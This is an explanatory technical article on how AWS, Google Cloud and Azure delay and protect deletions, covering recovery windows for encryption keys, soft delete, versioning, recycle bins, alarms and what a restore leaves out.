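# Scheduled deletion and recovery windows in cloud infrastructure

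## What happens when something is deleted in the cloud

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure rent out servers, storage and databases that customers create and delete over the internet. Because some deletions are mistakes, providers wait before permanently destroying many kinds of resource. This delay after the delete request is called the recovery window, and someone can still undo the deletion during it. Some resources have a window of weeks and others have none. Providers also offer settings that block delete requests.

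In March 2024, Google Cloud added a recovery window to its storage service and turned it on for every bucket (a container for files), including existing ones. It did so because accidental and malicious deletion had been at the top of the data-protection concerns in its customer surveys, according to the company's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete*.

### One request under one identity

Anything a customer keeps in the cloud, such as a virtual server, database, storage bucket or encryption key, is called a resource. Customers manage resources through the provider's application programming interface (API), a set of named operations that programs can call over the network. The web console and command-line tool also work by sending requests to the provider.

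Almost every request is made under an identity, meaning the user, role or token to which the customer has attached permissions. According to AWS's *How IAM works* (IAM is the company's identity and access management service), AWS first checks the sender's credentials. It then gathers the details of the request, including the operation, the resource, the identity, and circumstances such as the network address and the time. Finally, it compares these details with the customer's policies. AWS denies the request unless a policy allows it, and a policy that explicitly denies it overrides any that allow it. The root user, the identity that comes with the account, can generally do anything in the account.

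The provider does not judge whether the deletion is a good idea, and the description of the request has no field for the sender's reason. An administrator, a nightly script and an AI agent (a language-model program that carries out tasks by calling tools and interfaces) all get the same decision if they use the same identity, unless the customer has written conditions that distinguish them.

A single web request can delete a database from Amazon's managed database service. The sample request on AWS's *DeleteDBInstance* reference page fits into one web address, which contains the name of the operation, the name of the database, a signature that proves the sender's identity, and a parameter that tells AWS to skip the final snapshot (a full copy of the database at one moment). The deletion takes longer than sending the request, depending on how much data there is and what backups AWS has to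 deal with, but nobody can cancel or reverse it once it has begun. AWS also removes the automated backups unless the sender asks to keep them, but it keeps snapshots that someone took by hand.

Deleting a database through the console involves more safeguards than doing it from the command line. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* explains that a person using the console has to type "delete me" into a box, and that databases created in the console have deletion protection switched on by default. On the command line, the sender needs only the database's name and a choice about the final snapshot. AWS support staff might be able to recover the database for up to six days after the deletion request, but a customer would be unwise to rely on this.

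### Scripts and cascades

Large customers seldom create their resources manually, one at a time. They describe the servers, databases and networks they want in a text file, and a program sends the requests that make the cloud match the file. Terraform, a widely used program of this kind from HashiCorp, keeps a record of what exists and compares the file with that record.

If someone removes a resource from a Terraform configuration file and then applies the file, Terraform destroys the real resource, as HashiCorp's *Destroy a resource* explains. Deleting a few lines of text can therefore delete a database, and the person doing it may think they are only tidying the file. A single command, `terraform destroy`, removes everything a configuration manages. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* notes that people would not typically want to do this to long-lived objects in production, and it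 describes a preview mode that lists what would be destroyed without destroying it. Applying the configuration again creates new copies of the destroyed resources, but a database rebuilt from the configuration alone has none of the old rows.

Deletions also spread because resources sit inside larger containers. On Google Cloud the usual container is a project, and shutting one down requests the deletion of every resource tied to it. On AWS, CloudFormation groups resources into a "stack". Deleting the stack deletes its resources one by one, unless the customer has set a different instruction for a particular resource.

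According to AWS's *DeletionPolicy attribute*, the exceptions to that rule vary by resource. CloudFormation takes a snapshot of most databases before deleting them, and it fails to delete a storage bucket that isn't empty. But by default it deletes secrets (stored passwords and access tokens) with a flag that rules out recovery. This is a purge, permanent destruction that ends a recovery window early or bypasses it, and here it happens without anyone choosing it. Even when CloudFormation has been instructed to retain a resource, it deletes the old one if someone edits a property that it can change only by building a replacement.

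### Deleted and erased

A deleted resource disappears from the console and stops responding, but its data usually lasts longer. Google Cloud divides the deletion process into four stages on a page it last updated in May 2024. The time limits are the same as those in its earlier whitepaper (Google Cloud, 2018).

1. **Request.** A customer deletes a resource, a project or a whole account. Google can also issue the request itself, for instance when a customer leaves.
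2. **Soft deletion.** Google marks the data as deleted, usually at once and with a goal of 24 hours at most, and Google Cloud makes it inaccessible to the customer at this point. An internal recovery period of up to 30 days may follow, depending on the service and the type of request. For a project, Google broadcasts a suspension signal to the products that hold parts of it, and a second signal when the period ends.
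3. **Logical deletion.** The storage systems mark the space as free and overwrite it over time. In Google's file storage service they also destroy the encryption keys. This generally takes about two months from the request, enough for two major clean-up cycles.
4. **Expiry from backups.** Google backs up its own systems daily, weekly and monthly, and the old backups age out. Google commits to having deleted the data everywhere within about 180 days of the request.

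Only the second stage gives a customer a recovery window. The figures are maximum times, so Google promises to finish deletion by day 180 but does not promise to keep any data until then. If no recovery period applies, the clean-up in the third stage can begin immediately after the request. The backups in the fourth stage exist so that Google can rebuild after an event such as the loss of a data centre. They hold customers' data in large combined snapshots, and Google may destroy the relevant encryption keys before a backup expires, which makes the data in it unreadable.

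### Data keys and master keys

Destroying a key can do the work of erasing data because of how providers encrypt what they store. Encryption at rest means that the data on the disk is scrambled, so that someone who steals the disk learns nothing without the key. Providers do this in two layers, a technique that AWS and others call envelope encryption. The storage system encrypts the data with a data key. It then encrypts the data key with a second key, the master key, and can store the encrypted data key right beside the data:

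- encrypted data = Encrypt(data key, data)
- encrypted data key = Encrypt(master key, data key)

To read the data, the system sends the encrypted data key to a separate key service, which holds the master key and never releases it unencrypted. The service decrypts the data key and returns it, and the system uses it to decrypt the data. Google Cloud splits data into chunks of up to several gigabytes and gives each chunk its own data key, so a thief who obtains one data key can decrypt only one chunk. Moving a large archive to a new master key also takes less work, because the provider re-encrypts only the small data keys.

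A great deal of data can depend on one master key. If someone destroys that key, the data keys encrypted under it cannot be decrypted, and neither can anything those data keys encrypted, including any backups. The encrypted data still exists, but with a few narrow exceptions, AWS considers it unrecoverable.

Customers cannot destroy Google's default master keys by mistake, because the keys belong to Google and typically cover many customers. The risk arises when a customer creates its own master keys, which customers often do to satisfy a regulator. AWS makes customers wait at least seven days before it destroys a key they created.

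A master key becomes unusable as soon as its deletion is scheduled, but the systems that depend on it may keep working for a time. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted disk attached to a running server. The server's hardware already holds the data key, so the disk can still be read and written. The failure comes when someone detaches the disk and tries to attach it again. Because nothing looks wrong until then, the detection delay grows, which is the time between a mistaken deletion and someone recognising the mistake.

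### Replicas and backups

Providers keep several live copies of most data, often in different buildings. These replicas protect against broken disks and data centre fires, but generally not against a mistaken deletion, because replication repeats every change, including deletions, on each copy. *Site Reliability Engineering*, Google's handbook on running large systems, has a chapter on data integrity, and the *SRE book notes*, a reader's summary of the book, warn that an errant delete will probably reach all the copies before anyone has isolated the problem.

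A backup is a copy of data from a particular moment, and later changes to the original do not affect it. AWS's *Disaster recovery options in the cloud* notes that continuous replication produces a copy with almost no lag but may not protect against unauthorised deletion as well as point-in-time backups do. Replication does better where the storage service also keeps old versions of each file. Backups lose whatever changed since the last one ran. The University of Washington's lecture slides *Data Integrity* list this drawback alongside the expense of backups. If the backup ran at two in the morning and someone empties a table at three in the afternoon, restoring the table from that backup loses thirteen hours of work.

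The effect of a deletion on a database's replicas depends on what is deleted. If someone deletes rows, the replicas drop them too. If someone deletes a whole database on Amazon's managed service, AWS turns each replica in the same region into an independent database that keeps its data. By default, AWS deletes the original's automated backups in that region, but copies in another region remain. A backup protects against a mistaken deletion only if the same request cannot delete it. Even then, if the backup is encrypted under the same master key as the original, mistakenly destroying that key makes both unreadable.

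### Four protections

Scheduled deletion and soft delete leave time to reverse a delete request. A deletion protection flag or a retention lock makes the request fail, so the resource remains available and there is nothing to restore. Whether a resource stops working after a delete request matters because people often discover from an outage that they have deleted the wrong thing.

| Protection | What it is | Does the resource stop working at once? | Who can undo the deletion? | Who can end the protection early? |
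|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled deletion | A delete request that sets a later date for destruction and that someone can cancel until then | Yes for an AWS master key, though a disk already in use runs on until it next needs the key | An identity with permission to cancel, until the date | For AWS master keys, nobody can go below the seven-day minimum |
| Soft delete | Removal from normal use at once, while the provider keeps a restorable copy for a set time | Yes | An identity with permission to restore, until the time runs out | Depends on the service: where it allows a purge, an identity with that permission |
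| Deletion protection flag | A setting that makes delete requests fail until someone turns it off | No | Nobody needs to, because the request fails | An identity with permission to change the resource's settings |
| Retention lock | A rule that stops data being deleted before a set date | No | Nobody needs to, because the request fails | In the strictest form nobody, administrators included; in looser forms, an identity with a special permission |

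## Scheduled deletion of encryption keys

Because so much data can depend on one master key, AWS and Google Cloud use scheduled deletion for the keys that customers create. A key does not work while its deletion is pending, so anything that still depends on it will often break while there is still time to cancel the deletion.

### From request to destruction on AWS

Customers can schedule the deletion of a master key in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) only if they created the key themselves, and KMS never deletes such a key unless someone requests it. According to AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion*, the request includes the key's identifier and, optionally, the length of the recovery window, which AWS calls the waiting period. The waiting period must be between 7 and 30 days and defaults to 30.

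KMS returns the planned deletion date and the key's new state, "pending deletion". From then on it refuses every request to encrypt or decrypt with the key, though the change may take a moment to reach all of its systems. It still accepts administrative requests, such as listing the key, editing its policy or cancelling the deletion. When the window ends, KMS destroys the key and all the data it stores about the key. AWS warns that this can happen up to 24 hours later than requested, and customers can look up the exact time. CloudTrail, AWS's log of API requests, records one entry when someone schedules the deletion and another when KMS carries it out.

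A single request cancels the deletion, but AWS's *Cancel key deletion* explains that the key returns in the disabled state. Cancelling saves the data, though jobs that need the key will keep failing until someone enables it in a separate step.

The web console gives more warning than the command line. According to AWS's *Schedule key deletion*, the console lets a person select several keys at once and shows when each was last used and how many were used recently. The person must also tick a box acknowledging that the keys will stop working immediately. A script that sends the same request gets back the deletion date, the key's state and the length of the window, but nothing about recent use.

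AWS (2026) introduced the last-used record in April. Before that, customers had to search CloudTrail, whose built-in history goes back only 90 days. AWS's *Determine past usage of a KMS key* explains that KMS stores only the last successful cryptographic operation and may take up to an hour to record it. In most regions, tracking began on 23 April 2026. If a key's only user is a yearly job that ran in January 2026, the console shows no use, and the customer has to check older logs to find that job. AWS has also published a sample policy that stops anyone from disabling a key or scheduling its deletion if the key was used in the past 365 days, but the record will not cover a full year until April 2027.

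AWS customers can keep a primary key in one region and replicas in others, so that data encrypted in one region can be decrypted in another. If someone deletes a replica by mistake, they can recreate it from the primary. KMS will not delete a primary while it has replicas. If someone schedules the primary for deletion, it stops working and enters a state called "pending replica deletion", where it can stay indefinitely. Its recovery window starts only after KMS has deleted the last replica. Replicas and primaries each have a recovery window of at least seven days, so a primary with replicas lasts at least 14 days after the first deletion request.

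### Why nobody can go below seven days

AWS has no operation that destroys a KMS-generated key immediately, so no user, including the root user, can bypass the minimum waiting period. The scheduling operation rejects any period shorter than seven days and has no option to skip it.

The seven-day minimum runs from the latest request, however, so a 30-day window alone guarantees only seven days. Another person could cancel the deletion on day three and reschedule it with a seven-day window, and KMS would then destroy the key on day ten. Customers can write policies that restrict which windows an identity may choose.

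Customers who supply the secret bytes of a key themselves, which AWS calls importing key material, are an exception. AWS's *Delete imported key material* explains that they can delete these bytes at any time, with no recovery window, and the key stops working right away. Importing the same bytes again makes the key work again, and AWS describes this kind of deletion as temporary. However, if the customer kept no copy outside KMS, a single request destroys the bytes permanently. Customers can also set an expiry date on imported bytes, and KMS deletes them automatically on that date.

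Some customers keep the key material outside KMS, in a dedicated hardware cluster or in another company's key manager. The KMS window does not apply when they delete it there.

For symmetric keys, which use the same secret to encrypt and decrypt, KMS ties encrypted data to the particular KMS key that produced it. If KMS deletes that key, a new KMS key made from identical bytes cannot decrypt the data. A customer who imports a symmetric key therefore needs both a copy of the bytes and the original KMS key, and the seven-day minimum protects only the KMS key.

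### Google Cloud KMS and Secrets Manager

Google Cloud's key service schedules individual key versions for destruction. Rotating a key (replacing its secret material) adds a new version, while the old ones stay available to decrypt older data. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* gives a default recovery window of 30 days. As on AWS, a version waiting for destruction does not work, and a restored version comes back disabled.

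On AWS, the person who requests the deletion chooses the length of the window. On Google Cloud, the person who creates the key chooses it, and nobody can change it later, according to Google Cloud's *Key version states*. A Google Cloud window can last from 24 hours to 120 days, and keys that accept only imported material can have no window. An operator therefore cannot shorten the window to delete a key sooner, or extend a 24-hour window that a colleague chose years earlier.

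Until 2024, the default recovery window for keys in Google Cloud KMS was 24 hours, though customers had been able to choose a different length since August 2021. Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS release notes* record the change to a 30-day default, which applied to new keys from 1 February 2024. Google also moved existing keys that used the old default, unless their owners opted out by 1 May. The documentation page that gives the 30-day default still includes a comment in its sample Go code saying that the key can be restored within 24 hours. An operator who believed it might give up on a key that was still recoverable.

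After the window ends, the key material can remain in Google's systems for up to 45 more days, but customers cannot get it back.

AWS Secrets Manager, which stores passwords and access tokens, has the same range of windows as KMS. AWS's *DeleteSecret* gives a minimum of 7 days and a default of 30. Programs cannot read a secret while its deletion is pending. AWS permanently deletes the secret some time after the window ends, as a low-priority background task, and does not guarantee when. It deletes replicas of the secret in other regions immediately.

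Unlike KMS, Secrets Manager lets users delete a secret immediately, with no recovery window. AWS (2018) added this option for automated jobs that repeatedly delete and recreate secrets. The recovery window interferes with these jobs because it reserves the secret's name, so trying to create a new secret under that name causes an error until the window ends. AWS's *How do I immediately delete a Secrets Manager secret* describes this error and offers immediate deletion as the solution. Immediate deletion is less dangerous here than it would be for a master key, because an administrator can usually reset a lost password but nobody can rebuild a lost key.

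| | AWS KMS | Google Cloud KMS | AWS Secrets Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default window | 30 days | 30 days (24 hours before 2024) | 30 days |
| Shortest window | 7 days; none for imported key material | 24 hours; none for import-only keys | 7 days, or none with the purge option |
| Longest window | 30 days | 120 days | 30 days |
| Who chooses the length | Whoever requests the deletion | Whoever creates the key | Whoever requests the deletion |
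| After someone cancels | Key is disabled | Key version is disabled | Programs can read the secret again |

Other providers allow longer waiting periods. *Why Can't I Delete a CMK Immediately?*, from the German company T-Systems, gives a range of 7 to 1,096 days (three years) for customer master keys (CMKs) in its cloud. Microsoft's Azure Key Vault uses soft delete.

### Loss of use as a test

KMS cannot show customers what still depends on a key, because it neither stores nor counts the data they encrypt. Making the key unusable during the recovery window is a practical way to find out. If a program still needs the key, its request fails, alerting the customer to the mistake in time to cancel the deletion.

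This works only if the program tries to use the key soon enough. The deletion is caught in time if:

- time until the next use + time to notice the failure and cancel < recovery window

If someone mistakenly schedules a key for deletion at a random point in the cycle of a job that uses it, the chance that the job runs before the window closes is the length of the window divided by the interval between runs, capped at 100%. A 7-day window gives a monthly job about a 23% chance of running in time and a yearly job about 2%. A 30-day window is long enough for nearly every monthly job to run, but only 8% of yearly ones. Google's longest window, 120 days, gives a yearly job a 33% chance. These figures are upper limits on the chance of catching the mistake, because someone also has to notice that the job failed.

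Suppose that at 10:00 on Monday 2 November 2026 an operator schedules the wrong key for deletion. Three jobs use the key. One runs every night at 02:00, another at 02:00 on the first of each month, and the third on 15 January each year.

| Job | First run after the mistake | With a 7-day window (ends 9 November, 10:00) | With a 30-day window (ends 2 December, 10:00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly | 3 November | Fails with six days left | Fails with 29 days left |
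| Monthly | 1 December | Fails three weeks too late | Fails with 32 hours left |
| Yearly | 15 January 2027 | Fails more than two months too late | Fails six weeks too late |

The nightly job reveals the mistake after 16 hours under either window. If someone investigates and cancels the deletion, the monthly and yearly jobs are safe too, because they use the same key.

Suppose the company had moved the nightly job to a new key in October. With a 7-day window, nothing fails until 1 December, after the data is lost. With a 30-day window, the monthly job fails early on a Tuesday morning, and the team has until 10:00 on Wednesday to find the cause and cancel the deletion. If only the yearly job still uses the old key, neither window helps.

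Thirty days is also slightly too short for some monthly jobs. If the operator makes the same mistake at 10:00 on 1 December, a few hours after the monthly run, the window ends at 10:00 on 31 December, 16 hours before the next run. AWS might delete the key late enough for the job to fail while the key can still be recovered, but nobody should rely on that.

### If the key kept working until the last day

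A provider could instead let the key work normally until the window closed. In the first example, with a 30-day window, the nightly job would first fail on 3 December, 16 hours after the key was destroyed. All three jobs would fail only after the key could no longer be recovered. The window would help only if somebody read the log or a notification and realised that the key was still needed, even though nothing had broken.

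The advantage of that design is that a mistaken request causes no immediate outage. Under the design that AWS and Google use, one wrong request can stop a business that needs the key every minute, and the business stays down until someone cancels the deletion and enables the key again. The recovery window does not prevent this outage, but the AWS and Google design still seems a good trade for encryption keys, because an outage of a few hours is reversible and the loss of the key is not.

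### Two cases the test can miss

The first is the running disk from the previous section, which needs the master key only when someone attaches it. AWS notes that a disk in continuous use can go months or years without a request to KMS. To an observer, this looks the same as the design in which the key works until the last day, except that the disk can keep working long after that day.

Suppose the server has been running since June and the operator schedules the key for deletion on 2 November with a 30-day window. KMS destroys the key on 2 December, but the server keeps running. In March an engineer stops the server for maintenance, and the disk will not attach when it starts again. The detection delay is four months, and the data is gone. The last-used record would also have been misleading, because it would have shown that the key was last used in June.

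The data stays readable until the engineer stops the server. Someone who learned of the mistake in February could presumably copy the files to a disk encrypted under another key. AWS advises checking that a key has no associated disks or snapshots before deleting it, however long ago anyone last used it. The customer can also restart the servers during the window, so that any disk that needs the key fails while the customer can still cancel the deletion.

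The second case is a backup that someone reads once a year, perhaps for an audit or a recovery drill. If the same key also encrypts new backups, the next nightly backup fails and reveals the mistake. But companies replace keys, and an old key may be needed only to read old backups. No program uses it between reads, and a 30-day window has about an 8% chance of including the yearly read. If the company reads its backups only after a disaster, it may not find out that the key is gone until it tries to restore its data.

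People who delete keys on purpose usually choose ones that look idle. Busy keys are easy to recognise, so the users that a careful person overlooks are mostly those that rarely need the key, and a 30-day test is likely to miss them. The test is more likely to catch mistakes such as a wrong identifier in a script or a click on the wrong row, because the key could then be a busy one.

Both providers recommend disabling a key before scheduling its deletion. Requests that use a disabled key fail in the same way, but the provider doesn't set a date to destroy it, so the test can last as long as the least frequent job requires. Google gives the example of a process that runs every quarter, for which the customer should keep the key version disabled until the process has completed successfully. On AWS, the customer can meanwhile look for failed requests in CloudTrail. Google Cloud's *Control key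 version destruction* explains that organisations can make this step compulsory. They can also give the permissions to disable and to destroy to different people. Disabling a key still won't reveal that a running server's disk depends on it unless someone restarts the server.

Neither method works for public keys. Some master keys come in pairs, with a public key that anyone can use to encrypt and a private key that stays in KMS to decrypt. Anyone who has downloaded the public key can keep encrypting with it while the deletion is pending and after KMS has destroyed the private key. They get no error, but once the private key is destroyed, nobody can ever decrypt anything they encrypt.

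### Alarms on a key pending deletion

A failed job is a warning only if someone sees it. AWS customers can set up an alarm that emails them when a program tries to use a key that is pending deletion. AWS's *Create an alarm that detects use of a KMS key pending deletion* describes the chain:

1. CloudTrail logs the failed request, with an error message saying that the key is pending deletion.
2. A filter in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, searches the log for that message and counts the matches.
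3. An alarm goes off as soon as the count reaches one.
4. A notification service emails the people on a list.

Customers must set all of this up themselves. AWS's *Creating an Amazon CloudWatch alarm to detect usage*, an older copy of the instructions, adds that the customer must first create a CloudTrail trail and send its logs to CloudWatch. Each recipient must also confirm their email address before receiving messages. A team can still complete these steps on the day it schedules the wrong key for deletion, but it is better to complete them beforehand.

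The alarm email does not name the key or the operation that failed, so the recipient has to look in the log. AWS sends an email each time the alarm changes to its alert state, so if one key pending deletion keeps the alarm on, a failed request for another may not produce a second email. Anyone investigating should look for every key named in the log, not just the first.

In the example with dates, the nightly job would trigger this alarm at about 02:00 on 3 November. The monthly job would trigger it on 1 December, which would leave the team 32 hours. The alarm would not go off for the yearly job or the running disk, because neither requests the key during the window. It also cannot detect people using a public key outside AWS.

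A different alarm reacts to the delete request itself. *4.7 Ensure disabling or scheduled deletion of customer created CMKs is monitored*, from the security company Tenable, gives a filter that matches any request to disable a key or schedule its deletion. Its name comes from the CIS benchmark, a security checklist. This alarm would send its email soon after 10:00 on 2 November, whichever jobs used the key, when the operator could probably still remember what they had meant to delete. It goes off for routine deletions as well as mistakes, so it depends on a recipient who knows what the key protects.

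## Soft delete, trash and old versions

Microsoft's Azure Key Vault, which stores keys and passwords, uses soft delete, whereas AWS and Google Cloud schedule a key's destruction. Many services that store files, disks and backups also use soft delete. A soft-deleted resource stops working and a timer starts, as with a key awaiting destruction. But the resource also disappears from ordinary listings, so the deletion looks finished to anyone who doesn't know where to find it.

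### How a deleted file comes back

Suppose a program deletes the file `invoice.pdf` from a Google Cloud Storage bucket that has the default settings. The sequence, according to Google Cloud, is this:

1. Cloud Storage marks the file as soft-deleted and keeps its contents.
2. The file drops out of listings unless someone specifically asks to see soft-deleted files. Nobody can read, change or overwrite it, and the only operations left are listing and restoring it.
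3. A timer runs for seven days, and nobody can purge the file during that time.
4. If someone sends a restore request before the timer ends, Cloud Storage makes a new live copy in the same bucket. The soft-deleted original stays until its own timer runs out.
5. If nobody does, Cloud Storage destroys the file.

The timer keeps the length it had when the file was deleted. If an administrator extends the bucket's window from 7 to 30 days on Wednesday, a file deleted on Tuesday still disappears the following Tuesday. Turning soft delete off doesn't shorten the timer on files already deleted, but files deleted after the change are gone at once.

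The window also has to be long enough for the restore itself. When Google Cloud launched the feature, it said it could restore about 10 million files an hour. At that rate, a billion files would take about four days, so with a seven-day window, a team that lost that many would have less than three days to notice and start restoring them.

When a whole bucket is deleted, its files stay hidden until someone restores it. At launch, customers had to ask Google to recreate the bucket, but they can now restore it themselves. The web console can restore the bucket and its files together. The command-line tool restores an empty bucket, and the files need a second request, as Google Cloud explains. An operator who sees the empty bucket could easily conclude that the files are lost.

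### Google's three layers

Google's own products delay deletion at three levels, according to the company's handbook, *Site Reliability Engineering*. Each level catches errors made by different people.

The first is the trash folder. Gmail users can recover a deleted message without help within 30 days. The handbook treats trash as the main defence against users' own mistakes.

When a user empties the trash, the application performs a soft delete, which hides the messages from everything except administrative tools. Support staff can use those tools to restore them. Soft deletion is the main defence against developers' mistakes, such as a new clean-up job that deletes messages from the wrong accounts. It also helps users who emptied the trash too soon and those whose accounts were hijacked, since hijackers commonly delete the owner's data before using the account to send spam.

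The third level, which Google calls lazy deletion, is in the storage system. When an application deletes data, it loses access immediately, but the storage provider keeps the data for up to a few weeks. Lazy deletion is mainly a defence against mistakes by the provider's own developers, and a second defence against mistakes by outside developers who build on the service.

The lower levels are needed because code can bypass the upper ones. According to the handbook, the most devastating sudden deletions at Google came from developers who didn't know the existing code and were working on deletion jobs, especially batch jobs. Such a job can delete records directly without setting the application's "deleted" marker. Google therefore built soft delete into the storage interface, so that new code gets it automatically. It did this for Blobstore, an internal service for large files, and reports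 that soft delete saved Blobstore's clients from much worse losses on multiple occasions. The handbook doesn't give the number of those occasions, or of the times soft delete failed.

For a company that runs its application on Google Cloud, the bucket's soft delete serves much the same purpose as lazy deletion. The application needs no extra code, and it can't avoid the delay unless its identity has permission to change the bucket's settings.

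### Defaults and limits

Some of these protections are on from the start, and others do nothing until a customer sets them up.

| Resource | On by default? | Default window | Window a customer can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Storage files and buckets | Yes, except for a few incompatible kinds of bucket | 7 days | 7 to 90 days, or 0 to turn it off |
| Azure Blob Storage files ("blobs") | Yes for accounts created in the web portal; no for accounts created with PowerShell or the command line | 7 days in Microsoft's template | 1 to 365 days |
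| Azure Key Vault vaults, keys, secrets and certificates | Yes for new vaults, and nobody can turn it off | 90 days | 7 to 90 days, chosen when creating the vault and then fixed |
| Old versions of files in Amazon S3 | No | No time limit | Until a person or an expiry rule deletes the version |
| Disks in the AWS Recycle Bin | No | None without a rule | 1 to 7 days |
| Disk snapshots and machine images in the AWS Recycle Bin | No | None without a rule | 1 to 365 days |
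| Google Cloud projects | Yes | 30 days | Fixed |

According to Microsoft, soft delete is on by default for Azure storage accounts created in the web portal but not for those created with a script. Elsewhere, Microsoft describes the feature as disabled by default, which is true only of accounts created with a script. Large customers mostly create their resources with scripts, so they most need to check the setting.

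AWS's *How does Recycle Bin work?* explains that the AWS Recycle Bin needs a retention rule in each region. A rule can cover every resource of one type in the region, or only those with a particular tag (a label that the customer attaches). If a customer deletes a resource that matches no rule, AWS deletes it permanently. A rule based on tags protects a new disk only if someone tags it, so a rule for the whole region seems safer. AWS's *Considerations for Recycle Bin* adds that the first rule for a type of resource in a region may take a while to start working. Once a resource is in the bin, nobody can purge it early.

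Until November 2025 the bin held only snapshots and machine images (templates for starting servers). AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025) announced its extension to disks. Previously, a customer who deleted a disk had to rebuild it from the last snapshot and lost any data written since. Now the customer can recover the disk as it was when deleted, for up to seven days.

AWS sends its "volume deleted" event when it permanently removes a disk from the bin, not when the disk enters the bin. A team whose alarms rely on this event learns of a mistaken deletion too late to reverse it.

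### When the container goes too

The protection on a file may not apply if someone deletes the container it sits in. Azure's soft delete for blobs does not cover deleting a whole container, and Microsoft offers a separate setting for that. It doesn't cover deleting the storage account either, and Microsoft recommends locking the account against deletion.

Google Cloud allows 30 days to restore a deleted project, but the project's storage may be lost sooner. Google's *Delete and restore projects* says that storage may disappear after seven days, or immediately if the bucket had soft delete turned off. Google's Cloud Storage documentation says that customers cannot use soft delete to restore any bucket or file in a deleted project. The two accounts conflict, and a cautious customer should plan for the second, stricter one.

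In *Cloud storage bucket recovery after deleting a project*, a post on Google's user forum, Arine describes deleting a project that seemed to be unused. Two weeks later it turned out that web pages were still loading pictures from its storage. Arine restored the project and reconnected its billing account, and some of the resources came back, but the bucket did not. This is one user's report, and it doesn't establish whether the bucket had soft delete on, but the outcome fits either version of Google's documentation. Google recommends keeping a copy of critical data in a bucket that belongs to a different project.

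### Overwriting and old versions

A program can destroy data without deleting anything. If a script saves an empty file over `customers.csv`, the provider never receives a delete request, so a soft delete that responds only to those requests does not keep the old contents.

Google Cloud Storage avoids this by treating the overwritten contents as a deleted file and keeping them for the same window. Azure generally does something similar: before it overwrites a blob, it takes a snapshot of the old contents and soft-deletes the snapshot. There are some exceptions:

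- Azure keeps nothing when a program changes part of a page blob, the format behind some virtual machine disks, with the usual write operation.
- It does not preserve old metadata (descriptive details stored with the file).
- If someone overwrites a blob in the cheap archive tier, Azure permanently deletes the old contents.
- In accounts with a hierarchical namespace, which have real folders, soft delete covers deletions but not overwrites. Versioning isn't available for those accounts, so neither feature can recover an overwritten file.

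Azure has three types of blob, and uploading one type under the name of a soft-deleted blob of another type permanently deletes the recoverable data. Someone who uploads a replacement to fix a mistake could destroy the original this way, so it is safer to restore the original first.

Amazon's storage service, S3, can keep every version of a file instead. AWS's *Retaining multiple versions of objects with S3 Versioning* explains that saving a file again adds a new version and keeps the previous one. Deleting the file adds a "delete marker", which becomes the current version. A program that asks for the file then gets a "not found" error, but AWS's *How S3 Versioning works* shows that anyone with the right permission can still fetch an older version by its identifier. Deleting the marker undoes the deletion.

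S3 versioning has no time limit and keeps old versions until an expiry rule removes them or someone deletes a specific version. Deleting a specific version is permanent and leaves no delete marker. Versioning is off by default, and a customer who turns it on can later suspend it but can't return the bucket to an unversioned state.

Keeping old versions doesn't always protect against deletion. At Google, revision history helped engineers recover from some kinds of data corruption, but not from most accidental deletions. According to the handbook, this is because some systems treat deletion as a special case and remove the earlier states along with the current one. In such a system, a document with 40 saved revisions can be restored after a bad edit, but deleting the document also deletes its revisions. S3 avoids this because a simple delete only adds another entry to the history.

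The handbook advises applying soft delete to the revision history as well. Azure customers can do this by turning on both versioning and soft delete, as Microsoft recommends. Versioning then keeps the old contents when someone overwrites or deletes a blob, and soft delete keeps a version that someone deletes. The restore request brings back the deleted versions but leaves the blob without a current one, so someone has to copy an old version into place.

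Recycle Bin works at the level of whole disks. If someone erases the files on a disk but doesn't delete the disk, the bin has nothing to recover, and the customer needs a snapshot to restore them.

### What a restore leaves out

Recovering deleted data is often only part of the repair. When someone deletes an Azure key vault, Azure also deletes the vault's role assignments, which record who may use it, and its Event Grid subscriptions, which notify other programs of changes. Microsoft warns that recovering the vault does not restore them. Programs that relied on the lost assignments can't use the recovered keys until someone grants access again. A team that kept no record of the old permissions would have to work them out during the outage.

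According to Google Cloud's *Buckets*, restoring a bucket brings back its permissions, custom metadata and tags, but not its managed folders, which can have their own permissions. Someone might have to recreate those permissions before anyone can restore the files they covered.

Files restored on Google Cloud also get a new creation date, so a rule that deletes files a year after creation starts counting again. They go into Standard storage, whatever class they were in before. Standard storage costs about 17 times as much as Archive storage at Google's current single-region prices, so a company that restores a large archive should move it back to the cheaper class.

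AWS's Recycle Bin restores a disk with its tags, permissions and encryption status, and a snapshot with its sharing permissions. Before restoring a machine image, the customer has to restore the snapshots it depends on. If the snapshots' window ended before the image's did, nobody can recover the image, so AWS advises giving snapshots at least as long a window as the images that depend on them. AWS's backup service doesn't resume managing a snapshot it created after the snapshot is restored, so the snapshot stays until someone deletes it by hand.

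A restored Google Cloud project has no billing account attached, and it may be a few hours before anyone can attach one. Some services take up to 36 hours to work fully again, and the registrations that let users sign in to applications can take one to three days. Someone who deletes the wrong project and notices within five minutes could still face an outage of a day or more.

### Why names stay reserved

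A provider can't restore a deleted resource to where programs expect to find it if something else has taken its name. Azure therefore blocks anyone from reusing a deleted vault's name until the recovery window ends, and it keeps the vault's DNS record, which directs its web address to the right place. Blocking reuse also improves security, because programs that still had the old address might otherwise send their requests to a stranger's vault.

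The restriction applies to the vault's owner too. A team that deletes a test environment every evening and rebuilds it every morning under the same names will get an error for up to 90 days. As with AWS Secrets Manager, the quick fix is to purge the old resource, after which it can't be recovered. If the team has turned on purge protection, an optional lock, it can't purge the vault and has to recover it or wait for the window to end, as Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection* explains.

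Google Cloud Storage does not reserve the name of a deleted bucket. Google Cloud warns that if "you or anyone else" creates a new bucket with that name, nobody can restore the old one until the new one is deleted. A stranger could take the name, and the customer would have no right to delete the stranger's bucket. More likely, a colleague sees programs failing and creates an empty bucket to get them working. The team then has to copy out any data the programs have written to it, delete it and restore the old bucket.

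Restoring a single file is easier, because Google replaces any live file of the same name with the restored one and soft-deletes the live file. Google reserves project IDs permanently, so a company that wants to keep using an ID should delete the resources inside the project rather than the project itself.

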